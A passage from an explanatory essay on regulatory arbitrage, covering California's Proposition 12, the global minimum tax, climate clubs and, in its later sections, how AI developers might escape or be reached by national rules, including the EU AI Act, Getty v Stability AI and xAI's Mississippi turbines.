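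If a rule still binds a firm after it moves, the saving S in the cost condition falls close to zero, so cheaper moving makes little difference.

### Banning the sale as well as the production

British demand for chicken rose by 24 percent between 2012 and 2022. Over the same period, local groups were blocking plans for new chicken farms, and chicken imports almost doubled. Gould (2025) warns in *Five insights from farm animal economics* that blocking a farm in one place can leave more animals in worse conditions elsewhere. Most of the imports came from the EU, where chickens live much as they do in Britain, but a growing share came from Brazil and Thailand, where Gould says there are no welfare regulations. The figures don't separate the effect of the blocked farms from that of cheaper foreign chicken, and blocking farms may have reduced demand slightly by raising prices.

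A ban on hen cages can fail in the same way. Suppose a dozen eggs cost $3.00 to produce without cages and $2.20 with them, and transport from the next state adds 30 cents. If a state bans cages but still lets shops sell eggs from caged hens, farmers across the border can supply them for $2.50 a dozen. The state's own farmers close or move, and its shops go back to selling eggs from caged hens.

If a state bans both caging hens and selling eggs from caged hens, a farmer who moves the cages abroad can no longer sell the eggs at home. The sales ban is a market-access rule, which applies to anything people sell or use in a territory, wherever it was made. The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems the same way. A sales ban alone would let farmers keep caged hens in the state and export the eggs, so California bans both.

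Animal Ask's *Imports to meet UK animal welfare standards* warns that British farmers who face cheaper, lower-welfare imports may press the government to weaken its own standards. Requiring imports to meet the same standards would remove that pressure. Animal Ask doubts that the requirement would change much abroad, though the effect depends on how important the British market is to each foreign industry.

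Companies can do something similar without a law. When a supermarket chain promises to stop selling caged eggs, the promise covers eggs from every country. But it binds only that chain, and the chain can break it.

### Proposition 12 and the Supreme Court

In 2018 California's voters approved Proposition 12, which, among other things, forbids the sale of whole pork from a breeding pig or her offspring if she was confined in a way that stopped her from lying down, standing up, stretching her limbs or turning around freely. Many American farms keep pregnant sows in crates that confine them this way. California imports almost all of its pork, so a ban that applied only to farms in the state would have helped very few pigs.

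Two farming groups challenged Proposition 12 and lost by five votes to four in the US Supreme Court's *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). They relied on the Constitution's Commerce Clause, which gives Congress power to regulate trade between states. Courts have long inferred from this clause a limit on state laws, known as the dormant Commerce Clause, that applies even when Congress has passed no law. It mainly stops states from protecting their own businesses by burdening those of other states. The farming groups conceded that Proposition 12 treats Californian pig farmers the same as everyone else, so they had to argue on other grounds.

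They first proposed that a state law is almost always invalid if its practical effect is to control trade outside the state. The Court rejected this because the precedents they cited all involved protectionism, such as a New York law that stopped out-of-state dairy farmers from undercutting the minimum milk price New York guaranteed its own. It also pointed out that nearly every state law has some effect beyond the state's borders.

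The groups then asked the Court to weigh the burden on trade against the benefit to Californians. Under *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), a court may strike down a law if the burden is "clearly excessive" compared with the benefit. The five justices in the majority rejected this argument for different reasons. Neil Gorsuch, Clarence Thomas and Amy Coney Barrett thought that no court could weigh farmers' costs against voters' moral and health interests, and that the choice belonged to voters and legislators. Sonia Sotomayor and Elena Kagan thought courts could weigh them, but that the groups had not shown a substantial burden. Barrett thought the groups had shown a substantial burden. The four other justices would have let this part of the case continue.

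*Ross* lets a state ban a product because of how someone made it elsewhere, if the state treats its own producers the same way. A moral reason may not always be enough to uphold such a ban, because six of the nine justices thought courts could weigh a moral benefit against an economic burden. A challenger with better evidence might try again.

Trade treaties also limit which foreign goods a state may ban, but they leave some room for moral objections. In 2014 the World Trade Organization's appeal judges accepted that the EU could ban seal products to protect public morals, although they objected to how it applied the ban's exceptions.

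### What the pork law has done

California began to fully enforce its pork rules in January 2024. *Updated Evidence on the Impact of Proposition 12 on Pork Prices* (Lwin, Keller and colleagues, 2026) compares prices there with prices in the rest of the country, leaving out Massachusetts because it has a similar law. Pork covered by the law cost about the same in California as elsewhere before enforcement, and 14 percent more in the two years after. Pork loins went from 2 percent cheaper than elsewhere to 30 percent more expensive. Sausage, which the law exempts, was 8.6 percent more expensive in California both before and after, which is good evidence that the law caused the other increases.

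Shoppers in California and Massachusetts paid about $403 million extra over those two years. Farmers received about 30 percent of this and meat packers kept 16 percent. The other 54 percent was added between the packing plant and the shop. Some of that may be profit, and some may be the cost of keeping two kinds of pork apart. California's share of national pork purchases fell from 8.5 to 7.1 percent. Poorer households seem to have cut back most. E&E News' *New USDA data shows California’s animal welfare law increased pork prices* reports a government finding that low-income Californian families bought 22 percent less pork.

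The benefit to pigs is harder to measure. Lwin and colleagues estimate that farms meeting the standard supplied at least 12 million pigs over the two years. If a sow raises about 25 pigs a year, those farms needed somewhat more than 200,000 sows, some of which would have lived outside crates anyway. Pork labelled as meeting the standard rose from 3.4 percent of wholesale volume before enforcement to 5.3 percent after, though some farms may have started preparing earlier.

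California's sale ban stops farmers from escaping its rule on pork they sell there, but it hasn't changed how most American sows live. Pork companies have kept two supply chains, one for states with strict rules and a much larger one for everyone else, so the California effect is weaker than the one David Vogel found with cars.

A sale ban also doesn't cover exempt products, and it depends on someone checking farms in other states, because a pork chop looks the same however the sow lived. It works best in a large market, since exporters might stop selling to a small state that tried it. It does little about acts that produce nothing for sale at home, such as an experiment on embryos in a foreign clinic.

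### Attempts to override the law

The Supreme Court left Congress free to override Proposition 12, and pork producers have pressed lawmakers to do so. In April 2026 the House of Representatives passed a farm bill with a provision called Save Our Bacon, which would have stopped California from applying Proposition 12 to pork from other states. The Senate's version left the provision out.

The law has given some farmers a reason to defend it. In *‘If the wrong bill passes, I could lose my market’*, Moynihan (2026) interviewed Joe Maxwell, a Missouri hog farmer who co-founded a group that opposes the provision. Maxwell gets about 5 percent more for hogs he sells in California than elsewhere, and would lose that premium if crated pork could compete there again.

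Negotiators from both chambers released an agreed bill without the override on 6 December 2026 (Farm Policy News, *Farm Bill Deal Reached*, 2026). Humane World Action Fund, a campaign group that fought the provision, counts this as the fifth failed attempt in Congress since 2008 (*Major victory for farmed animals*, 2026). The bill still needed a vote by 11 December (Cameron, *Long-Awaited Farm Bill Deals Multiple Blows to China*, 2026).

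The federal government also sued Michigan over its ban on selling eggs from caged hens, arguing that the ban conflicts with a federal law on egg inspection. In October 2026 a judge dismissed the case because the government had no standing, without deciding whether the two laws conflict (Arney (2026) quotes the ruling in *Federal judge dismisses Department of Justice lawsuit over Michigan’s cage-free egg law*). A judge in California let a similar case proceed but allowed the state to appeal on standing (Law360, *9th Circ. Invited To Take A Crack At Feds' Calif. Egg Law Suit*). The pork company Triumph Foods is still suing over Proposition 12, although a court has dismissed most of its claims (Neeley (2026), *Prop 12 lawsuit survives key ruling*).

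### Top-up taxes

A state can also let a firm benefit from a laxer rule elsewhere and then charge it for the difference. The global minimum tax does this with corporate profits. It is meant to make multinationals with yearly revenue of at least €750 million pay at least 15 percent on their profits in each country. More than 130 countries agreed on its outline in 2021, and it began to apply in 2024.

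Suppose a company reports $100 million of profit in a tax haven with a 5 percent rate. It used to pay $5 million in tax. Now the country where its parent company is based can collect another $10 million, which brings the total to 15 percent. The table shows what happens if the haven chooses a different rate.

| Haven's tax rate | Haven collects | Parent's state collects | Company pays |
|---|---|---|---|
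| 0% | $0 | $15 million | $15 million |
| 5% | $5 million | $10 million | $15 million |
| 15% | $15 million | $0 | $15 million |

The company pays $15 million whichever rate the haven chooses, so a low rate no longer attracts it. A haven that stays at 5 percent lets another government collect $10 million a year that the haven could have collected itself. Bermuda, Jersey and the United Arab Emirates all introduced 15 percent taxes on large multinationals in 2025.

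If the parent company's state doesn't take part, a backup rule lets other states where the company operates collect the missing tax, so the system doesn't need every country to join. The lax state then loses revenue to a strict one, whereas in the two-state example the strict state loses business.

The tax misses a lot. A company whose home rate is 25 percent still saves $10 million by reporting that $100 million in a haven, half of what it saved before. Smaller companies are exempt. The rules also exempt some profit in proportion to a company's payroll and buildings in a country, so governments can still use low taxes to attract real factories. They can also give money back through subsidies and certain tax credits. Companies and tax offices have to calculate an extra tax bill for every country, which is expensive.

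American companies now have a much larger exemption. The United States has its own minimum tax on its companies' foreign profits, but it largely averages those profits across countries, so high taxes in Germany can offset low taxes in a haven. In 2025 Republicans in Congress proposed a retaliatory tax on investors from countries that applied the backup rule to American firms. They dropped it in June, after the other G7 countries agreed to exempt US-owned groups. In January 2026 the more than 140 countries that negotiate tax rules through the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, adopted a version of that deal.

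Under the deal, a foreign country can't top up the tax on profits that an American group earns elsewhere. Bermuda can still collect 15 percent on what the group reports there. But if Bermuda abolished that tax, no other foreign government could collect the difference, and the American tax might not cover it. Havens therefore have some reason to undercut other countries again, at least for American business. The countries in the deal plan to review its effects by 2029.

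Top-ups work well for taxes because any government can collect the missing money. If a factory abroad has no fire exits, a charge on its owner doesn't protect the workers inside, but it can change the owner's decision. Clothing factory A, for example, saves $1.5 million a year by moving to a state without a fire rule. If its home state charged $1.5 million a year on clothes from factories without fire protection, A would gain nothing by moving. A factory already abroad could avoid the charge by installing fire protection.

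The EU does this with carbon. Since January 2026 its border charge has applied to imports such as steel, cement and fertiliser, based on the carbon dioxide emitted in making them. Importers can deduct any carbon price the producer has paid abroad. A government whose steelmakers export to Europe can therefore collect the money instead of the EU by taxing carbon at home, much as Bermuda can by taxing profits. But officials have to measure emissions in foreign steelworks, which is harder than checking a tax rate, and putting a price on a sow's confinement would be harder still.

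### Why plain agreements fail

If every state adopted the same rule, no one could escape it by moving. But each state may gain by not adopting it. Suppose ten countries are deciding whether to cut their carbon emissions. Each cut costs the country that makes it 5 and gives all ten countries a benefit of 1. If all ten cut, each has a net gain of 5. But if only nine cut, the tenth gains 9. Every country would rather be the one that doesn't cut, so a promise with no penalty for breaking it is likely to fail.

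When business is mobile, the temptation to stay out of strict rules grows as more states adopt them. Suppose ten financial centres each handle 10 units of corrupt money. Nine adopt strict rules, which stop half of their 90 units and send the other half to the tenth. The total falls from 100 to 55, but the tenth centre now handles all of it and has far more to lose by adopting the rules.

Something like this seems to be happening in the business of hiding corrupt fortunes. For decades, bankers, lawyers and estate agents in places such as London and Switzerland helped foreign officials and their families turn bribes into respectable property. Soares de Oliveira and Heathershaw (2025) argue in *‘Come meet us in Dubai’* that as those places tightened their rules, sensitive business moved to more permissive centres, including Dubai, Hong Kong and Singapore. The title is what an executive told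 a wealthy African client whom his firm had long served from London. Swiss commodity trading and wealth management firms moved important parts of their business abroad after regulators and journalists began to scrutinise them more closely.

Soares de Oliveira and Heathershaw believe the shift is large but say that nobody has measured it exactly. Much of the business in these centres is legal, and firms have other reasons to go there, such as access to capital. The two scholars also say that enforcement in the West still lags badly and that professionals there who help the corrupt face no real sanction. Stricter rules may therefore be pushing firms out mostly through paperwork, publicity and the fear of future penalties. The move can make the problem worse in one respect, because most of the new centres are in authoritarian states with no free press or campaign groups to watch them.

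One proposed remedy is to tie the law to assets, since a house in London stays there even if a banker moves to Dubai. The law would treat the whole network of corrupt officials and their advisers as organised crime. Prosecutors could then charge an adviser for working with the network, without proving that each asset came from a crime. Swiss prosecutors took this approach to Gulnara Karimova, the daughter of Uzbekistan's former president, in an investigation that involved 12 jurisdictions. The remedy wouldn't stop people from keeping money in Dubai, but it would make the money less useful to anyone who hopes to spend it in Europe.

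### Climate clubs

In *Climate Clubs* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus proposes a way to stop countries from staying out of an agreement. Members of the club would agree on a minimum carbon price and put a tariff on all imports from countries outside it. The tariff penalizes countries for not joining, regardless of how much carbon went into a particular product, so it can be simple and affects even countries that export few polluting goods.

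In the ten-country example, a country that joins the club pays 5 for its own cut and gets back only 1 of the benefit, so joining costs it 4. If each member's tariff costs an outsider 1, a country facing five members loses 5 by staying out and only 4 by joining, so it joins. Once all ten are in, any country that leaves saves 4 but loses 9 to tariffs. But an outsider facing only three members loses 3 by staying out, so it doesn't join, which is why the club works only if enough large countries start it together.

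Nordhaus tested the idea in a computer model of 15 regions. Without penalties, only groups that did very little were stable. With small tariffs, a large group held together and cut emissions substantially, though this became much harder when the target carbon price was high. The model doesn't show whether real governments would accept the tariffs. Outsiders could retaliate, consumers in the group would pay more for imports, and a uniform tariff on outsiders would conflict with existing trade rules unless countries changed them.

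A club could enforce other common rules in the same way, including a ban on dangerous experiments. The penalty has to exceed what a country gains by staying out, and that gain may be very large for the last country without the rule. A powerful country can also use threats to get special terms, as the United States did with the minimum tax. A club's tariffs can also be unfair, since rich countries could use them to force poor countries to adopt standards that mainly protect factories in rich countries.

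### The case against closing every gap

If Virginia's ban on interracial marriage had applied across the United States, the Lovings could not have married in Washington, D.C. When the stricter of two rules is unjust, the looser one gives people a refuge, and a common rule takes that refuge away.

The risk is easy to put in numbers. Suppose any legislature has a 20 percent chance of wrongly banning a good medical treatment. If one rule covers everyone, there is a 20 percent chance that nobody can get it. If ten states decide independently, the chance that all ten ban it is

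0.2¹⁰ ≈ 0.0000001

or about one in ten million. Real states copy each other's mistakes, so the true chance would be much higher, but still lower than 20 percent unless they all copied perfectly.

The same calculation gave the opposite result for the dangerous laboratory. A refuge is therefore worth a lot when a treatment mostly affects the patient, but much less than the protection of a common rule when an experiment could start a pandemic.

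The method used to close the gap also matters, because some methods can restrain firms without taking away a persecuted person's escape. California's pork law doesn't stop anyone from moving to Iowa and eating what they like, and a minimum tax on multinationals leaves people free to emigrate. But a worldwide ban on an act, or a law that punishes citizens wherever they go, can remove that escape altogether.

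Another objection is that market-access rules let large markets impose their morality on small ones. Brett Kavanaugh, one of the four justices who disagreed with the outcome in *Ross*, wrote that California was trying to impose its "moral and policy preferences" on the rest of the country, and that other states could copy the method on issues from immigration to abortion (quoted in Howe 2023, *Court upholds California animal-welfare law*). States might refuse goods from companies that pay for their employees' abortions, or from companies that don't. A pig farmer in Missouri can't vote in California, and a small state that disliked California's policies could do little in return.

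Bad rules can also spread this way. Knoll and Mason, in *Bounding Extraterritoriality*, recall that California once required flame retardants in products such as mattresses and children's pyjamas, and the whole country suffered because the chemicals turned out to damage health and the environment. They also mention that Texas's rules on teaching evolution affected school textbooks elsewhere.

The evidence on pork partly answers the objection. About 95 percent of wholesale pork still doesn't carry the label, so California has not imposed its standard on the nation, and its own shoppers have paid much of the cost. Farmers who don't want to meet the standard can sell elsewhere, though that helps less if they depend on the Californian market.

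*The Dormant Commerce Clause and Moral Complicity in a National Marketplace*, a 2024 note in the Harvard Law Review, replies on moral grounds that a state has an interest in not being complicit in what it considers wrong. On this view, California is only refusing to buy from some Missouri farms, not governing them. The note proposes that courts ask only whether the state has a sufficient moral interest, and leave it to Congress to reunite the market if it wants to. The reply has force, since nobody thinks a person must buy from a supplier they consider cruel. But a state is refusing on behalf of residents who would have bought the pork. A test that any sincere moral belief can pass would also allow the abortion boycotts Kavanaugh feared.

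Knoll and Mason would instead limit states with a test from tax law, which asks what would happen if every state adopted the same kind of rule. If every state regulated both the production and the sale of pork, meat sold across state lines would have to satisfy two states' rules instead of one. So they would make each state choose between regulating production and regulating sales. This would protect small states from large ones, and it wouldn't require judges to weigh morals against money. They predict that California would choose to regulate production, to avoid becoming a haven for cruelty. But that would bring back the original problem, because California produces so little pork and its shops could again sell meat from crated sows.

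The last worry is that common rules stop states from experimenting. In 1932 Justice Louis Brandeis wrote that a state may "serve as a laboratory" and try new policies "without risk to the rest of the country". If all states have to follow one rule, nobody can find out whether a different one works better. Changing an international agreement also usually takes the consent of many governments.

Brandeis's argument for letting states experiment supports both Proposition 12 and its critics, because a ban on crated pork is itself an experiment, and California could hardly have tried it without banning sales. Common rules can leave room for other experiments. A minimum standard lets any state adopt stricter rules, and an agreement can expire unless its members renew it. A minimum does rule out experiments with laxer rules, which is a real loss where they would harm only people who agreed to take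 part. But Brandeis was defending experiments whose risks stay inside the state that tries them, so his argument doesn't cover experiments that endanger other countries.

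## Moving AI development to escape AI rules

A developer can train an AI model in one country and offer it almost everywhere else within days, so very few of the people the model helps or harms may live in the country that regulates its training. As with factories and ships, whether a developer can use this to escape a rule depends on what has to cross the border.

### What can move and what can't

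A finished model is the easiest part of AI development to move because its weights, the numbers it learns in training, are a computer file. A trillion weights stored at one byte each take up a terabyte, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can send abroad in about 13 minutes. If the developer publishes the weights, people in any country can keep copies, and no government can recall them.

A training run, the long computation that produces the weights, can also move easily if suitable machines already exist abroad, because the developer can rent them and direct the work from home. A company can change its legal seat through paperwork and send data work, such as labelling images, to almost anyone with an internet connection. Researchers can move more easily than most workers because many governments want them, but they still need visas and may have families who want to stay.

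The data centres used to train advanced AI are hard to move. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist et al., 2024) reports that developers train the most advanced models in data centres with tens of thousands of specialised chips. The largest sites cost tens of billions of dollars and need as much electricity as a city. An owner can build the next one abroad, but only where there is enough power and the government will let the chips in. Customers don't move either, so a company that sells to Europeans has to deal with European law wherever it trains its models.

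A rule on training is therefore fairly easy to escape for a small model and difficult for a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time). In *Offshore*, an early forecast, Nussbaum (2023) expected AI to develop its own version of offshore finance. He imagined a firm trying to sway a neighbouring country's election using a holding company in Bermuda, an algorithm from Ireland, data from a country with weak privacy law and a data centre in Brazil, and sending the profits to Guernsey.

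Nussbaum argued that if shipowners can escape rules even though ships are large and easy to track, AI companies should be able to do so more easily. This seems right for small models and for published models that anyone can run. The comparison works less well for frontier training, because a data centre is subject to the law of the place where it stands and can't change jurisdiction as a ship does by changing its flag.

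### Threats to leave

It is easier to find examples of AI companies threatening to leave a jurisdiction than of companies leaving. In May 2023, while the EU was negotiating its AI Act, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might stop operating in Europe if it couldn't comply. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites this threat among the ways companies have argued against regulation. Within days Altman said OpenAI had no plans to leave, and it has since opened several European offices.

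Altman was threatening to give up customers, not to move development. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks that spring, after the country's privacy regulator ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. It restored the service after adding privacy notices and an age check, without having to move its researchers or its training.

A year later, OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harm. OpenAI warned that the bill would drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, replied that it would cover any developer doing business in California, wherever the developer had its offices. A lab that left the state would still have had to comply unless it also gave up its Californian customers.

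Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024 and signed a milder law a year later. OpenAI and Anthropic kept their headquarters in San Francisco. Their staying is weak evidence about what a strict law would do, since California never enacted one. But a threat to leave can weaken a rule even if the company would never have left, and the public can't easily tell how much the threat influenced the result.

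### Training abroad: Getty Images v. Stability AI

Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI in London over Stable Diffusion, a model that makes pictures from written descriptions. Getty's main claim was that Stability had infringed its copyright by copying its photographs to train the model. But Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd* reports that Getty eventually accepted it had no evidence of training in Britain. TechnoLlama's *Getty Images v Stability AI* reports that early versions of the model came from Amazon's cloud servers outside the country. Getty dropped the claim, so the court never decided whether training on copyrighted pictures without a licence is lawful in Britain.

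Getty also relied on a rule similar to California's ban on selling pork from crated sows. Under British law, an imported article can count as an "infringing copy" if making it in Britain would have infringed copyright. Without this rule, a publisher could print pirated books abroad and ship them to Britain. Getty argued that Stable Diffusion was such an article because people in Britain could download it.

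In *Getty Images -v- Stability AI* (2025), the High Court judge accepted that a model could count as an article and that downloading it could count as importing it. But she held that Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy because it had never contained Getty's photographs. On this reading, the law stops people importing copies but not products made by copying. California's pork law, by contrast, bans the sale of meat from crated sows even if they were raised in other states.

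The University of London's *AI, Copyright and the Limits of UK Law* (2026) concludes that companies can avoid British copyright law by training models abroad. This fairly describes the position after the judgment, but it may change. The High Court let Getty appeal, and Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* previewed a hearing in November 2026. Slaughter and May's *High Court grants Getty permission to appeal* explains that if Getty wins on the meaning of "infringing copy", the judges will then have to decide whether making the model in Britain would have broken the law.

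Stability may not have been practising arbitrage. It needed many chips, which Amazon had abroad, and some of the underlying research came from German universities. But a company that wants to avoid British copyright law now knows not to train in Britain, though it would still face the law of the place where it does train. Getty is also pursuing Stability in California, and says the training took place in the United States, according to the law firm Mills & Reeve.

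### xAI's turbines across the state line

Elon Musk's company xAI trains and runs its chatbot, Grok, at data centres in and around Memphis, Tennessee. One of them, Colossus 2, gets electricity from gas turbines just over the border in Southaven, Mississippi. In April 2026, the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, filed a *Complaint* (2026) in federal court alleging that xAI and a subsidiary installed 27 turbines there between August and December 2025 without an air permit.

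Under the federal Clean Air Act, a plant in an area that meets air-quality standards needs a special permit if it could emit 250 tons or more of a pollutant a year. The permit requires the best available pollution controls. The NAACP estimates that the turbines could emit more than 1,700 tons a year of nitrogen oxides, which help form smog. It alleges that the pollution also reaches people in Tennessee.

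The two states are under the same federal act, so any difference between them came from how officials applied it. Rozier reports in *NAACP sues xAI over data center turbines in Southaven* that Mississippi officials told xAI it could run the turbines without a permit because they were "temporary" and "mobile". This resembles the earlier evidence on pollution and labour, where states seemed to undercut each other mostly through weaker enforcement.

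In October 2026 the judge refused to dismiss the case and held that the turbines are not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's air-quality plan, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026). Ireland (2026) reports in *Mississippi Court Rejects SpaceX’s Bid to Toss Out Southaven Turbines Lawsuit* that she also confirmed the NAACP's right to sue. She has not yet decided whether xAI broke the law. If the NAACP wins, xAI will have misjudged the law, as Zhang's team may have done in Mexico, rather than found a lawful escape.

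It is also uncertain whether xAI crossed the state line to escape a rule. Residents of Boxtown, a mostly Black part of Memphis, had already fought the company over unpermitted turbines at its first data centre, less than ten miles from Southaven. That gave xAI a reason to look elsewhere. But it also needed a large site near Colossus 2, and might have picked Southaven anyway.

The Justice Department sided with xAI and tried to end the lawsuit, but the judge rejected the attempt, according to Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities*, a page by lawyers for the NAACP. Bot Mutiny reports that when xAI asked an appeals court to pause the case, it argued that the military relies on Grok for targeting. A company whose product the government needs has less reason to move abroad, since it can ask for protection at home.

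Mississippi has granted a permit for 41 turbines at the site, and opponents are challenging the permit (Southern Environmental Law Center, *Groups appeal air permit for xAI’s personal power plant in North Mississippi*, 2026). In May the NAACP asked for an emergency order, and its lawyers said in *NAACP asks court for emergency action to stop illegal air pollution* (2026) that xAI had added more unpermitted turbines.

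The neighbours can't move nearly as easily as the turbines. The complaint describes a couple who live about five and a half miles away, in a house that has been in their family for more than 20 years. One of them has been in hospital with breathing problems. They had never meant to leave, but they have talked about moving.

### Manus and China's response

Manus, an AI agent that carries out tasks such as research and coding, was built by a startup that operated mainly in China. In 2025 the company moved its headquarters to Singapore, took a core group of engineers with it and dismissed much of its Chinese staff. That December Meta, the owner of Facebook, agreed to buy it for more than $2 billion.

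In January 2026 China's commerce ministry said it would examine whether the deal complied with Chinese law on exports, technology transfer and overseas investment. Officials reportedly stopped two of the founders from leaving the country during the review. In April the state planning agency prohibited the purchase and told the companies to undo it.

Manus is the clearest recorded case of an AI company moving its base between countries, but it is a doubtful example of moral arbitrage. The company had good commercial reasons to leave China, because American investors and suppliers face restrictions on dealing with Chinese AI firms. The Chinese rules in dispute protect China's control over technology, and nobody has shown that Manus left to do something China considers wrong.

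The case shows that a company's legal home can be a poor guide to who has power over it. Manus had become Singaporean on paper, and Meta mostly wanted its code and people. But the founders still had ties to China, and Chinese officials could act when the founders were in the country. Beijing's response restrained people as well as a firm, and restraints on people are harder to justify.

### Data and labour from places with weaker protection

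AI companies can keep their laboratories at home and buy inputs such as data labelling abroad. In 2021 OpenAI hired Sama, an outsourcing firm, to label text describing violence and sexual abuse in order to train a filter to detect it. A *Time* investigation found that Sama's workers in Kenya took home about $1.32 to $2 an hour. Some described lasting distress from what they had to read.

The jobs may have paid as well as others nearby, but matching local conditions is a low standard for a company that could have afforded better, as it is in ethics dumping in medical research. But low Kenyan wages would probably have attracted the work even if American law had protected such workers no better than Kenyan law did, so saving money explains more of the move than escaping a rule does.

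The country where the work is done can sometimes hold the foreign buyer responsible. Kenya's Court of Appeal ruled in 2024 that former Facebook moderators could sue Meta in Kenya, although a contractor, Sama, had employed them. If other countries did the same, using a contractor would protect a company less.

Companies can also collect data from people in a strict state and process it in a laxer one. Clearview AI, an American firm, built a facial-recognition service from billions of photographs it collected from the internet, including pictures of people in Britain. The British regulator fined it £7.5 million in 2022. Clearview argued that British data protection law didn't cover its work, which it did abroad for foreign law enforcement. Crane (2026), in *Six members of 11KBW in the Court of Appeal on territorial scope*, announced that the Court of Appeal would hear the question in October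 2026.

Getty's copyright claim about training depended on where the copying happened, which a developer can change by renting servers elsewhere. A privacy law, however, can apply because of where the people in the photographs are. To avoid a law that applies on that basis, a developer would have to leave those people out of its data.

### How the EU AI Act reaches foreign developers

The EU's AI Act applies to foreign companies that sell or supply an AI system or general-purpose model in the EU. It also applies if they use a system abroad and people in the EU use its output. So an American company can't escape the Act by keeping its staff and servers in America. Many foreign providers must also appoint a representative in the EU whom regulators can contact.

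The act came into force in August 2024. Its bans on certain uses, such as some kinds of social scoring, took effect in February 2025, and its duties for general-purpose models followed in August 2025. In August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to fine the makers of those models.

The main rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, were also due to take effect that month. In May 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to delay them until December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI inside products such as machinery. They did so both because the technical standards that companies needed weren't ready and as part of a wider effort to make Europe more competitive. The delay is therefore at least partly the kind of loosening that theories of regulatory competition predict.

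*Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) looks at ways companies might comply with the letter of the EU AI Act while defeating its purpose. It cites estimates that compliance could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems and raise development costs by as much as 17 percent. Spread over four years, €400,000 is €100,000 a year. A small company that expects to earn less than that from Europe will stay out of the market, while a large one has a strong incentive to look for a cheaper way to enter it.

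Yew and colleagues sort the methods by how much of the act a company tries to avoid:

- **Staying outside its scope.** A company could run its AI abroad and have a person there read the output and make the final decision about someone in Europe. It could then argue that only a human decision had entered the EU.
- **Using an exemption.** The act exempts systems made solely for scientific research and loosens some rules for open-source models. A company could label commercial work as research, or publish a model in a form that few others can use.
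- **Choosing a lighter category.** A company could present a system for schools, which would be high-risk, as a general-purpose model that happens to be useful in education.

Only the first method is moral arbitrage, because the other two exploit distinctions within one body of law, as Uber did with its drivers. It may also fail, because the act's preamble covers output that a foreign provider intends for use in the EU, and a regulator may not believe that a clerk who approves every recommendation is really deciding anything. Google tried to escape an Illinois privacy law by pointing out that it had processed the data on remote servers. The court refused to dismiss the case because residents had taken and uploaded the photographs in Illinois.

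The rules are weaker on training. Makers of general-purpose models must have a policy to comply with EU copyright law, and the AI Act's preamble says this applies wherever they train. But Yew and colleagues consider it an open question whether EU copyright law covers training abroad. If it doesn't, a company that trains abroad could meet the policy requirement without EU copyright law restricting that training.

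Yew and colleagues acknowledge that they found little documented use of these methods, and they support several with examples from other fields, such as Japan's use of a scientific research exemption to keep killing whales. Their list shows where regulators should look for these methods, but not how often companies use them.

A more serious gap exists even when developers use no tricks. A developer that trains a dangerous model abroad and keeps it for its own research hasn't supplied the model to anyone in Europe, so a market-access rule gives the EU little power over that developer until it wants European customers.

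### Choosing among national sandboxes

Companies may also be able to choose between regulators within the EU. The act requires each member state to have at least one AI regulatory sandbox, alone or with other states, where a company can develop and test a system under a regulator's supervision before selling it. The deadline was August 2026, but the 2026 changes extended it by a year.

Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, warns that interpretations of the act may differ between national sandboxes, tempting companies into "sandbox arbitrage". Governments have a reason to be accommodating because each hopes a good sandbox will attract AI businesses. A company that gets through the easiest sandbox can then sell across the whole EU.

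Companies may gain little from shopping around, though. Ahern points out that joining a sandbox is voluntary, that a sandbox can't relax the act's rules, and that completing one doesn't create a legal presumption that the system complies. Companies also worry about revealing secrets. But a company that follows a sandbox's guidance in good faith can avoid fines under the act, so a lenient regulator's advice is still valuable. Ahern wants the Commission and the AI Board, where member states are represented, to issue common guidance. That would give companies much less reason to shop around while leaving national regulators in charge.

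### Do strict rules drive developers away?

Recent industry warnings have focused more on countries falling behind than on companies leaving. In 2025 OpenAI told the US government that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". At a summit in Paris that year, Vice President JD Vance warned that too much regulation could kill the AI industry as it was taking off. If these warnings are right, a country with strict rules loses out even if no company moves, because developers elsewhere grow faster.

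Abiri calls the resulting policy the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win a race. He thinks it depends on three wrong assumptions.

The argument for deregulating AI to stay ahead of other countries assumes that speed creates a lasting lead, but Abiri cites figures showing that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9 percent to 2 percent in 13 months. It also assumes that regulation slows developers down a lot, but clear rules can reduce uncertainty and attract investment. Finally, it assumes that being ahead without safeguards makes a country safer, but its enemies soon gain the same capabilities. If every country reasons this way, the result is "mutually assured deregulation", a prisoner's dilemma like the one between the two states with one industry.

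The point about leads is strong, but it also raises a problem for regulators. If capabilities spread abroad within months, a strict rule at home may delay a danger by only a few months unless other countries adopt it too. A short lead could also matter more than Abiri allows if AI is speeding up AI research, because the leading developer could use those months to pull further ahead.

His claim about the cost of rules is harder to judge. Much of the research he cites concerns environmental regulation, where one review found generally small effects on competitiveness. But in technology, Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman found that investment deals for young European firms fell relative to those for American ones after the EU's privacy law took effect in 2018. Their study measures lost investment rather than firms leaving, and it doesn't count what people gained in privacy.

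A rule can also lead a company to abandon a project instead of moving it. Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, reviewed published sources, a database of AI incidents and a survey of practitioners to find out why organisations abandon AI systems. Law is one of the six groups of reasons they identified, and the others include cost, poor data, weak support from managers and opposition from users or staff. A company that blames regulation for cancelling a system may have had several other reasons.

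There is decent evidence that rules can affect investment and which products companies offer, but very little that AI rules have made frontier developers relocate. That may be partly because few strict rules have taken effect. Developers also have economic reasons to stay, since they can't easily leave their data centres and gain little by moving if a rule applies based on where their customers are.

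### Inviting labs to Austria or Britain

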